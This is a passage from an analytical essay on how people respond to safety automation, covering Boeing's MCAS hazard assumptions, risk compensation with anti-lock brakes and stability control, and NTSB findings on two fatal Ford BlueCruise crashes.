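Before certification, a manufacturer has to work out how each system might fail and rate the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how much protection the design needs. After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's ratings in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019).

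Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It rated this failure "major" in normal flight, a rating for failures that should be rare and might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload. With that rating, the design did not need a second sensor. When Boeing gave MCAS more power in 2016, it reviewed the rating and left it unchanged. According to KNKT, pilots who tried the stronger low-speed version in a simulator rated a false activation as only minor.

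The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would notice the trim wheel turning or the column growing heavier, and would promptly trim the aircraft back. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for, and use the cutout switches. Following FAA guidance, Boeing expected a response within about four seconds. The international panel found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times.

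Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim against MCAS immediately, as well as pull on the column. A rough comparison with the flight recorder data shows that the first opposing trim came about 11 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser on the Lion Air flight, and about 12 seconds after on the Ethiopian flight. The pilots may well have pulled on the column sooner.

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slow to respond to a runaway stabiliser. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds, over twice the expected time, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House Committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The committee treats it as one of the clearest warnings that Boeing missed. However, the pilot was flying the tightening turn used in certification,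 which leaves less room for delay than an ordinary climb, so the test did not show that a ten-second delay would be fatal on a normal flight.

A more serious flaw in the simulator tests was that Boeing's engineers imitated a false activation by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the broken sensor that might cause it. The test pilots therefore had one problem with fairly clear symptoms, and no stick-shaker warning or alerts about speed or altitude. The airline crews had to deal with several alarms at once, most of which pointed to something other than the stabiliser. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how such a combination would affect pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

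Boeing's tests showed that pilots could hold the aircraft with the column alone after one full activation, but not what would happen after several. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single one, which would be true only if the pilots fully corrected the effect of each activation before the next.

Some Boeing engineers had asked the right questions. In December 2015 one wrote, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot's trimming, a colleague wrote that a pilot could fight it and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety issue. At a meeting two days later, participants considered a sensor that wrongly read high. They decided against a redesign, reasoning that other systems, such as the stick shaker,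 would also be reacting and that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison. They did not ask how a crew would find the real problem among these alarms.

Pilots had little chance of learning about MCAS beforehand. Boeing wanted crews of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and notes from a 2013 meeting record a worry that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more training and closer scrutiny. In March 2016, hours after managers had approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made stronger, and the House Committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew.

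Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, described it as new, and disclosed its extension to low speeds. FAA staff had also watched the stronger version in flight tests. The international panel agreed that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. If that is right, better compliance alone would not have prevented the crashes, because the rules allowed Boeing to rely on a pilot response it had not tested under realistic conditions.

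### Maintenance and crew actions

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and did not blame Boeing alone. The crew who landed safely in Jakarta reported some of the faults but left out the stick shaker and their use of the cutout switches, so neither the mechanics nor the next pilots learned what had worked. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that the investigators also found that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults, and that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs.

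Boeing had made the fault harder to find. The MAX was supposed to display a warning when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. It failed to work on more than 80 percent of the fleet, including the Lion Air aircraft. Boeing had known about the error since 2017 and had planned to correct it in 2020.

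Investigators publicly disagreed about the cause of the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) held Boeing solely responsible, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), which also describes French and American objections. The NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and engine thrust alongside the MCAS activations, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The NTSB also suggested that the airline had not prepared its crews for stabiliser problems and that an object had struck the sensor. In the same comments, made public in December 2022, it said the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. A month later,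 the NTSB (2023) published further concerns about several of the report's findings.

The NTSB has a point that the pilots would not have had to keep pulling back on the control column if they had trimmed the aircraft fully before using the cutout switches. The earlier Lion Air crew had also shown that the fault was survivable. But the crews' mistakes do not excuse the hazard analysis, which was supposed to predict what ordinary crews would do. None of the crews on the three flights with this fault responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB itself wrote in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

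Its seven recommendations that year followed from this principle. It asked the FAA to require Boeing, and then other airliner manufacturers, to consider every alarm that could accompany a fault when they assume that pilots will respond quickly. It also asked for proper methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no satisfactory way to estimate how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design.

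### Limiting what MCAS could do

MCAS should be judged against a MAX without it, which might have been somewhat easier to stall than the older 737. Nobody can count the stalls that MCAS prevented. But to offset the deaths in its first 22 months of service, it would have had to prevent about two crashes of similar size, in conditions that airline crews very rarely meet, so it almost certainly caused far more harm than it prevented.

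In 2019 Boeing announced a redesign with three main changes. MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots could not override it with the column. Boeing also promised to revise its manuals and training. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

None of these limits required new technology. The House Committee points out that Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with similar limits for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker.

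| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as delivered | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | at least two | one | two, which must agree |
| Response to a reading that stays high | one movement | repeated movements | one movement if the reading is false |
| Power over the stabiliser | limited | up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total | limited |
| Effect of pulling back on the column | switches MCAS off | does not stop MCAS | can override MCAS |

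The second sensor makes a false activation less likely, and the other two changes make one less dangerous if it happens. Two sensors can still be wrong together, for instance if both freeze, as when ice blocked several speed probes at once on Air France 447. With the limits on movement, a crew should still be able to keep the nose up by pulling on the column, even if they never work out what has gone wrong. Under the original design, the crew had to identify the fault and correct the trim in time.

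Under the agreement rule, MCAS has to switch itself off when its two sensors disagree, because a computer cannot determine from two readings alone which one is right. The pilots then lose the help with handling that Boeing added MCAS to provide. This matters only if they also come close to a stall on the same flight, whereas in the original design one broken sensor was enough to endanger an aircraft that had been flying normally.

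## Anti-lock brakes: drivers who change how they drive

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) nearly always work as intended, unlike MCAS, which killed people by activating when it should not have. Yet ABS has hardly changed the number of fatal crashes. Researchers have studied it closely to find out whether people drive less safely in a safer car.

In an emergency, many drivers brake so hard that the wheels stop turning and slide. If the front wheels lock, the car keeps going straight no matter which way the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it may spin. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) detects a wheel that is about to lock, releases its brake for an instant and applies it again, many times per second. The driver only has to keep pressing hard, and can still steer.

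ABS performed very well on test tracks. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes emergency stops that NHTSA carried out between 1988 and 1991. No vehicle turned sideways in 494 straight-line stops with ABS on. With ABS off, vehicles turned sideways in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery wet sealant. ABS typically shortened stopping distances by 5 percent on dry concrete and 14 percent on ordinary wet roads. On gravel it lengthened them by 28 percent, because locked wheels pile up stones in front of them and stop sooner.

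A 1986 German study estimated that fitting ABS to every car would prevent 10 to 15 percent of accidents involving injury or heavy damage (cited in Broughton and Baughan, 2000, *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*). But *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that drivers in the early tests drove at a set speed and then braked. Such tests measure what the brakes can do if nobody changes how they drive (b in the formula for net change), so they cannot show whether people with better brakes will drive faster or follow more closely.

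### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

Aschenbrenner, Biehl and colleagues studied this in Munich by randomly assigning taxi drivers to taxis with or without ABS (*Improved safety through improved technical measures*). Random assignment matters because people who choose to buy safety equipment may already be more careful.

The company's taxis had 747 accidents between 1981 and 1983. The taxis with ABS had a slightly higher accident rate, but with this number of accidents, chance could easily have produced the difference and could also have hidden a modest benefit. They had somewhat fewer accidents that were the taxi driver's fault and clearly more that were someone else's.

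In 1985 and 1986 the researchers put accelerometers in ten taxis with ABS and ten without, and did not tell the drivers. In 3,276 hours of driving, very hard braking was more common in the taxis with ABS. Trained observers also posed as passengers on 113 trips along an 18-kilometre route. The drivers knew whether they had ABS but not that they were being assessed, and the observers did not know which taxis had ABS. Drivers with ABS cornered more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and merged less smoothly. They also got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to prevent a collision.

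Drivers with ABS may have braked hard partly because ABS let them do so safely, but that does not explain their poorer lane-keeping. The observers' expectations cannot explain it either, because they did not know which taxis had ABS. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

In Norway, researchers filmed 213 taxis heading for Oslo airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Drivers with ABS left a shorter time gap to the vehicle in front. They did not drive faster, but the traffic may have been too dense for them to choose their speed. Airbags made no difference to speed or following distance. The study did not randomly assign drivers to taxis with or without ABS, so it is weaker evidence than the Munich study, but the findings are consistent.

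A driver who follows closely and brakes hard is also easier to hit from behind. In crash records from five US states, cars with ABS were about 32 percent less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads, but about 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. Such collisions could account for some of the Munich accidents in which the taxi driver was not at fault. They could increase even without risk compensation, because a car that stops sooner leaves the driver behind less room to stop.

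### Fewer collisions, but no fewer deaths

Early US studies were disappointing, as Kahane and Dang recount. In January 1994 the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, compared damage claims for 1992 models that had ABS with claims for the 1991 versions, which did not. It found little or no difference, though many of the claims came from low-speed collisions that ABS could hardly have affected.

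NHTSA compared fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 in cars with and without ABS. It did not know how far the cars had travelled, so it used collisions between vehicles on dry roads, which ABS did not seem to affect, as a baseline. For every 100 of these collisions, cars without ABS had 42 fatal crashes in which they rolled over or hit a fixed object, while cars with ABS had 54, or 28 percent more. With ABS, fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads fell by 24 percent, and those with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and trains fell by 27 percent. Overall, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

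Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis for NHTSA with data from 1995 to 2007 on cars and light trucks, which include pickups, SUVs and vans.

| Type of crash | Fatal, cars | Fatal, light trucks | All, cars | All, light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1% fewer | 1% more | 6% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Running off the road | 9% more | 6% more | 1% more | 11% fewer |
| Hitting another vehicle, driver at fault | 4% fewer | 1% more | 17% fewer | 20% fewer |
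| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 13% fewer | 14% fewer | 8% more | 42% more |

The overall changes in fatal crashes are too small to distinguish from zero, but the reductions in all crashes are statistically significant, and non-fatal injury crashes fell by about as much. ABS is best at preventing collisions between vehicles, which are common and usually survivable. Run-off-road crashes kill a larger share of the people involved. The last row combines pedestrians with animals such as deer, which may be why its fatal and overall figures differ.

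The contrast is sharpest on wet, snowy and icy roads, where ABS is most likely to activate. Cars with ABS had 37 percent fewer at-fault collisions with other vehicles on these roads, but 34 percent more fatal crashes in which they ran off the road.

### Risk compensation or misuse?

If drivers with ABS took bends faster, risk compensation could explain why more cars ran off the road. But there are other possible explanations. ABS makes a noise and shakes the pedal when it activates, which may have startled some drivers into lifting their foot off the brake. Others may have pumped the pedal, which was good practice with older brakes but stops ABS from working properly. ABS also keeps the steering working during hard braking, so a driver who wrenches the wheel in panic may steer off the road, whereas a car without ABS would slide straight on.

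Misuse should fade as drivers learn how the brakes work, while risk compensation should, if anything, grow as they come to trust them. In 1995 NHTSA, manufacturers and insurers began teaching drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes fell from 28 percent to an average of 9 percent in the data from 1995 onwards. Misuse therefore probably explains much of the early increase, although improvements to ABS may also have contributed to the decline.

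Harless and Hoffer (2002), as summarised by Kahane and Dang, found that the early increase was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. Between 1993 and 1995, these drivers had 64 percent more fatal crashes than expected in cars with ABS, while sober drivers had 11 percent fewer. The excess among drinking drivers had disappeared by 1996–98. Drinking drivers may take more risks, but they may also be worse at using an unfamiliar brake.

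Broughton and Baughan's survey of about 21,000 British car owners also suggests that knowledge mattered. Drivers with ABS reported about 10 percent fewer accidents than those without. Adjusting for mileage, age and other differences shrank the gap to 3 percent, which could be chance. Men up to 55 had 16 percent fewer accidents with ABS, while women had 18 percent more, though the increase was not quite statistically significant. Among drivers with ABS, those who knew more about it had fewer accidents. But even the best-informed older men tended to have more accidents than older men without ABS, so lack of knowledge about ABS cannot be the whole explanation.

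NHTSA's research, which included simulator tests and long-term observation of ordinary drivers, found little evidence that ABS made people drive more aggressively. The Munich drivers may have behaved differently because they drove for a living and could earn more by driving faster. Kahane and Dang had no convincing explanation for the remaining 9 percent increase. Fatal side-on crashes into fixed objects rose by 30 percent, which is consistent with either panicked steering or taking bends too fast.

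### Peltzman's trade-off and Wilde's thermostat

Peltzman used ordinary economics to argue in 1975 that drivers trade some safety for a quicker arrival. Seat belts and padded dashboards make a crash less harmful to the driver, he reasoned, so drivers choose to go faster. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes Peltzman's conclusion that additional deaths outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them. Robertson disputed this, citing other research in which seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths.

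A 1996 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with ABS were more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants and less likely to be in crashes that killed other people. This is the opposite of the shift Peltzman described, but it does not refute him, because ABS helps a driver avoid hitting a pedestrian and a seat belt does not. If drivers did become more aggressive, the effect was too small to cancel that benefit to pedestrians.

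*An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, a 2006 study that used data on individual drivers, offers Peltzman some support. It found that more safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get airbags and ABS. After allowing for this, it found no significant effect of either device on safety. Drivers may have offset the whole benefit by driving less carefully, or the benefit may have been too small for the study to detect.

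Peltzman's reasoning allows for drivers to compensate for added safety to any degree. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* points out that it also implies a benefit to drivers, who save time by driving harder. A count of deaths omits this benefit, though pedestrians who face the added danger don't share in it.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde, 1982), arguing that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the target level of risk that people accept. In this theory, drivers work like a thermostat. They compare the danger they perceive with the danger they accept, and if a new device makes the road feel safer, they drive less carefully until the two match again. Only measures that change the target, such as rewards for driving without accidents, have a lasting effect. In Evans's notation, the theory implies that f is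 −1 for every safety device that doesn't change the target.

Wilde, Robertson and Pless, in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, argued the case for and against. Wilde's evidence included countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Drivers were very careful at first and had fewer accidents, but the reduction disappeared once they found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. Wilde also cited the Munich taxis. In a fourth year, the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with bad records, and accidents fell sharply in taxis with and without ABS.

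Both examples show that people respond to danger and incentives, which partial compensation would also predict, but not that drivers return to a fixed level of risk after every improvement. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that the rate of car deaths in the United States fell by an average of 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010. That compounds to a fall of more than 90 percent. Wilde's defenders can answer that the target itself fell, but if the only evidence for a lower target is a lower accident rate, no accident rate could count against the theory. Dekker had the same objection to explaining accidents by complacency.

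### Stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) is a better test of Wilde's theory, because its effects should have disappeared if drivers always restored their old level of risk. ESC builds on the hardware of ABS and compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to slide, ESC brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring it back on course. Unlike ABS, it can act before the driver brakes or notices any danger.

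NHTSA estimated in 2007 that electronic stability control (ESC) reduced fatal crashes by 14 percent for cars and 28 percent for light trucks that already had anti-lock brakes (ABS). Fatal crashes off the road fell by 36 percent for cars and 70 percent for light trucks, far more than ABS had increased them. These early improvements lasted. In data up to 2011, ESC reduced fatal crashes that began with a rollover by about 60 percent for cars and 74 percent for light trucks.

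*Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024), the most recent meta-analysis, found average reductions of 38 to 75 percent in rollovers and other single-vehicle crashes, the types ESC mainly targets. Results varied widely between studies, and af Wåhlberg and Dorn suspect that the averages are too high, because careful drivers may have been more likely to choose cars with ESC and drivers may take years to adapt to it.

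They also question using one type of crash to measure exposure. Many studies count how often cars are struck from behind and assume that a safety device doesn't affect this. If drivers with the device follow more closely and brake harder, other cars will hit them more often. The study then overestimates how much these drivers drive, which makes the device look better than it is. This could have affected the results for ABS as well as ESC, since Kahane and Dang included cars struck from behind in their comparison group.

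Maheshri and Winston argue more broadly that police crash records leave out journeys without a crash, and so cannot separate what a device does from how drivers respond to it. This is a serious problem for measuring risk compensation but a weaker reason to doubt that ESC saves lives, because the errors would have to be enormous to make fatal rollovers appear to fall by 60 percent if they had not fallen at all.

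### When people compensate, and by how much

Hedlund suggested asking four questions about any safety measure: whether people notice it, whether it affects what they do, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and whether they are free to do so. According to *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence*, for example, better brakes encourage people to drive faster, but shatterproof windscreens do not.

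ABS in Munich taxis met all four conditions. The drivers knew they had it, could feel it working, could brake later because of it, and could use the time saved to earn more. Most drivers rarely feel ESC activate, and it does little to shorten an ordinary journey. The same is largely true of automatic emergency braking. These explanations fit the results, but researchers proposed them after many of the results were known, and the taxi studies did not vary the four conditions one at a time.

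Noticing a safety device does not seem to be enough on its own to make people take more risks. Cyclists can feel a helmet throughout a ride, but it does not help them arrive sooner. The systematic review *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* found 23 studies of whether helmet wearers take more risks. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it.

Nobody has produced a reliable average for risk compensation across all safety devices, and af Wåhlberg and Dorn could not separate it from the other influences on their results. A rough estimate is possible for ABS. If engineers expected the 10 to 15 percent reduction in the German forecast, and crashes actually fell by 6 to 8 percent, then f is between about −0.2 and −0.6, meaning that drivers' behaviour cancelled between a fifth and three-fifths of the expected benefit. This probably overstates risk compensation,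 because it also includes misuse of the brakes and any optimism in the forecast.

Most of the evidence therefore suggests that people offset part of a safety device's benefit by changing their behavior, from almost none for seat belts and bicycle helmets to perhaps half for a device that drivers can use to go faster. The main exception among these car devices is ABS in fatal crashes, where f is close to −1 if engineers expected a similar reduction in deaths. Even there, some of the benefit was lost because drivers lifted their foot, pumped the pedal or steered off the road.

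## Cars that steer themselves under supervision

Anti-lock brakes, stability control and the crash-avoidance features that car makers have added since all leave the driving to the driver until something goes wrong. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect a vehicle ahead, warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. Lane-departure prevention nudges the steering when a car drifts across a line.

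Partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, steers the car and controls its speed for as long as it is switched on. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, with lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Examples include Ford's BlueCruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot.

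Car makers usually sell partial automation together with crash-avoidance features, and both use much the same sensors, but they affect the driver's job very differently. A driver with emergency braking drives as before, so if the system misses a hazard, the driver is still at the controls and probably looking at the road. Partial automation takes over the small, constant corrections that kept the driver occupied, and leaves the driver to watch for its failures. Bainbridge thought this kind of monitoring was impossible, and people in the complacency experiments did it badly when they had other tasks.

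### Emergency braking

Emergency braking has a strong safety record. In *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Mueller reports that systems that warn and brake halve crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Systems that only warn reduce them by 27 percent. Braking systems that recognise pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 percent.

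These figures come from crashes on public roads, so unlike the early forecasts for anti-lock brakes, they already reflect any extra risks drivers took because they had the feature. Drivers also tend to leave emergency braking on. Researchers who checked more than 2,000 vehicles arriving at dealerships in 2023 found it active in 93 percent of them. Most drivers rarely notice it, so they have little reason to switch it off.

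Automatic emergency braking works less well at high speed and when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle or a truck. Pedestrian detection can fail in the dark, though newer systems are better at it. Lane-departure prevention has a smaller effect, with US studies finding 7 to 12 percent fewer of the crashes it is designed to prevent.

Twenty car makers, which sell nearly all new cars in the United States, voluntarily agreed to fit emergency braking and had it on at least 95 percent of their ordinary cars by 2023. A stricter US rule, issued in 2024, will require new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and at least begin braking at up to 90 mph, by day and by night. The rule takes effect in September 2029, but NHTSA wants to postpone it until 2031.

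### The Nissan and BMW studies

There were good reasons to expect partial automation to prevent still more crashes. Drivers using adaptive cruise control keep longer distances and change lanes less often. Lane centring could stop a car from drifting at all, whereas lane-departure prevention has to correct the drift in time. In a study of Cadillac drivers on ordinary roads, hard braking was less common with General Motors' Super Cruise switched on than in similar conditions without it.

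Insurance claims did not show the expected benefit from partial automation. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compared claims in 2021 for Nissan Rogues and BMWs with different features (IIHS, 2024). Claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8 percent lower for Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking than for those without. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction. For BMWs, the reduction was 13 percent with emergency braking and 25 percent with adaptive cruise control as well, but partial automation brought no significant further reduction.

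But HLDI did not know where the accidents had happened. People use partial automation mainly on motorways, while many insurance claims come from low-speed bumps elsewhere, and these claims could have hidden a real benefit.

In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) looked for that hidden benefit in police crash reports from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. She used the same models, with manufacturers' records of each car's features and mileage estimates based on odometer readings. She counted only motorway crashes that partial automation might have prevented, in which the car hit the one ahead or unintentionally left its lane. She adjusted for state, model year, and drivers' age and sex.

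This time the results looked encouraging. Compared with Rogues that had none of the features, front-to-rear crash rates were 49 percent lower with collision warning and emergency braking, 54 percent lower with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62 percent lower with the full ProPILOT Assist package. Lane-departure crashes were 34 percent lower with ProPILOT Assist and lane-departure prevention than with neither. (The IIHS press release gives 44 percent, which does not match the paper.)

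Most of the 62 percent came from emergency braking, which a buyer could have without ProPILOT Assist, so the right comparison for partial automation is a car that already has emergency braking. Compared with those cars, ProPILOT Assist cars had 26 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation there, and below 37 mph the Rogue's lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. If ProPILOT Assist had been preventing the crashes, its advantage should have largely disappeared on these roads.

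| Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, compared with | Motorways | Slow roads |
|---|---|---|
| Rogues with emergency braking only: front-to-rear crashes | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Rogues with lane-departure prevention only: lane-departure crashes | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The advantage was at least as large on slow roads, so something else about the cars or their drivers was probably responsible. Headlights may partly explain it, because the difference in lane-departure crashes on motorways was largest in the dark. Rogues of those years had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better ones. Other IIHS research found that better-rated headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 percent.

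Headlights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. They should matter less for front-to-rear crashes, because a driver can see the tail lights of the car ahead. The night-time gap in lane-departure crashes was 43 percent, though this estimate is very uncertain. People who pay extra for driver assistance may also be more careful drivers.

The slow-road check has its own weakness, because Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on motorways. People who buy a motorway feature may do more of their driving on motorways. They would then have fewer slow-road crashes per mile of total driving simply because they spend less time on slow roads, and the study would underestimate any benefit on motorways. Cicchino's results therefore remove the evidence that ProPILOT Assist prevented crashes, but they don't show that it prevented none.

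Among BMWs, lane-departure crash rates were 11 percent lower with partial automation than with lane-departure prevention alone, a difference well within the range of chance. Cicchino did not compare front-to-rear crashes, because BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had more capable emergency braking. The better braking may explain why HLDI found a larger reduction for those cars.

The two studies also did not record whether partial automation was on at the time of a crash. Drivers in one trial of Volvo's system used it for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their motorway miles, depending on the version, and Super Cruise was never used in more than a quarter of the cars that had it. If drivers used a system for a fifth of their motorway miles and it prevented half of the relevant crashes during that time, the total would fall by only 10 percent, too little for the Rogue study to detect.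 Low use could also hide an increase in crashes.

The cars were also from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. But Mueller, whose overview runs to December 2026, writes that "we don't know if it improves safety" and describes HLDI's other studies as mixed. A 2022 comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, which Cicchino cites, found no meaningful difference in the relevant motorway crashes.

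The possible benefit is also limited, because motorways are already the safest roads. Mueller cites an estimate that if automation drove every mile on US interstates without crashing, road deaths would fall by 17 percent and injuries by 9 percent. Real systems cover only some of those miles, and emergency braking already prevents many of the crashes. When partial automation is added to a car that has emergency braking, b in the formula for net change may be close to zero. If so, even a few deaths from new kinds of failure would make the total worse.

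### Two crashes with BlueCruise

A study of a few hundred crashes is unlikely to detect a rare, fatal kind of failure, but investigators can still work out how one happened. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) does this for two crashes that happened eight days apart in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

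The first crash was on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight, lit and almost empty. The Ford's driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds, but told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Shortly before the crash, another driver, who was steering by hand, had changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

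The driver had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera on the steering column and sounds an alert after five seconds of looking away from the road, but a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, with glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds at the road, and the system classified him as attentive throughout.

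The driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, both for looking away for at least five seconds straight. He looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. People who only glance at the road can easily miss something unexpected. In a laboratory study the NTSB cites, people who saw short clips of road scenes missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards when only one clip in a hundred contained one.

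The second crash killed two men on a motorway in Philadelphia. One had stopped to help the other, whose car had broken down in the left lane. The Ford hit the first stationary car at 72.4 mph, in roadworks with a limit of 45 mph. Its monitoring system had recorded, with high confidence, that the driver was looking at the road throughout the five seconds before the crash. A picture from the system's camera shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

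Investigators had a test driver in the same model of car look at a phone held between the steering wheel and the road. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera captured the driver's face but not objects in that position, so a driver could use a phone there without setting off an alert.

The Philadelphia driver was also drunk. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the state's legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test found the main active compound in cannabis. In San Antonio, the Ford's driver showed no signs of intoxication, but the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326. This may be why he had stopped in the lane, though investigators could not establish the reason.

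Alcohol makes the Philadelphia crash weaker evidence against partial automation. More than 12,000 people died in US crashes involving a drunk driver in 2023. Most of those crashes presumably involved no automation, and the Philadelphia driver might have crashed while steering by hand. The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence because its driver was apparently sober and knew the system well. The NTSB blamed both crashes partly on overreliance on the automation. People also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand, but several studies on ordinary roads have found that drivers look away for longer when partial automation is on.

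### Why the cars did not brake

Designers of driver assistance have to balance missed hazards against false alarms. Radar detects signs, bridges and overpasses as well as vehicles, and a car that brakes hard for a bridge may cause a crash behind it. Ford therefore designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, but the owner's manual did not mention this limit. Emergency braking has no such speed limit, but it acts only when the combined radar and camera data leave very little doubt. In Philadelphia, the system detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest confidence level.

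Ford told investigators that it would not expect this generation of emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle at night at motorway speed. In those conditions, both the cruise control and its backup, the emergency braking, were weak, so safety depended almost entirely on the driver.

Better braking could make injuries less severe even where it cannot prevent the collision. The NTSB calculated that a system able to stop just in time from 62 mph, as the new US rule requires, could have reduced an impact at 74 mph to about 39 mph. According to a crash study the NTSB cites, that would lower the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. The rule does not guarantee this, because it sets no minimum speed reduction for cars traveling faster than 62 mph.

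The NTSB also criticised choices that Ford had left to drivers. They can use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, which removes a layer of protection just when they may be paying less attention. Emergency braking was on in both crashes, so this option did not contribute to either. An optional form of cruise control adjusts the car's speed to the speed limit, but drivers can set it to go up to 20 mph above the limit.

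That feature was probably off in the Philadelphia crash. If it had been on and the camera had read the roadworks signs, which set a 45 mph limit, it would have held the car to 65 mph at most. Ford's map still showed a 55 mph limit, which would have allowed 75 mph. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the force of the crash.

BlueCruise was not an unusually careless design. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had both rated it favourably against its competitors, and Ford had restricted hands-free driving to mapped motorways, a kind of safeguard the NTSB had long asked other manufacturers to adopt. We cannot tell from two crashes how often such failures happen, or whether BlueCruise drivers crash more often than others.

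### Tesla and the limits of crash reports

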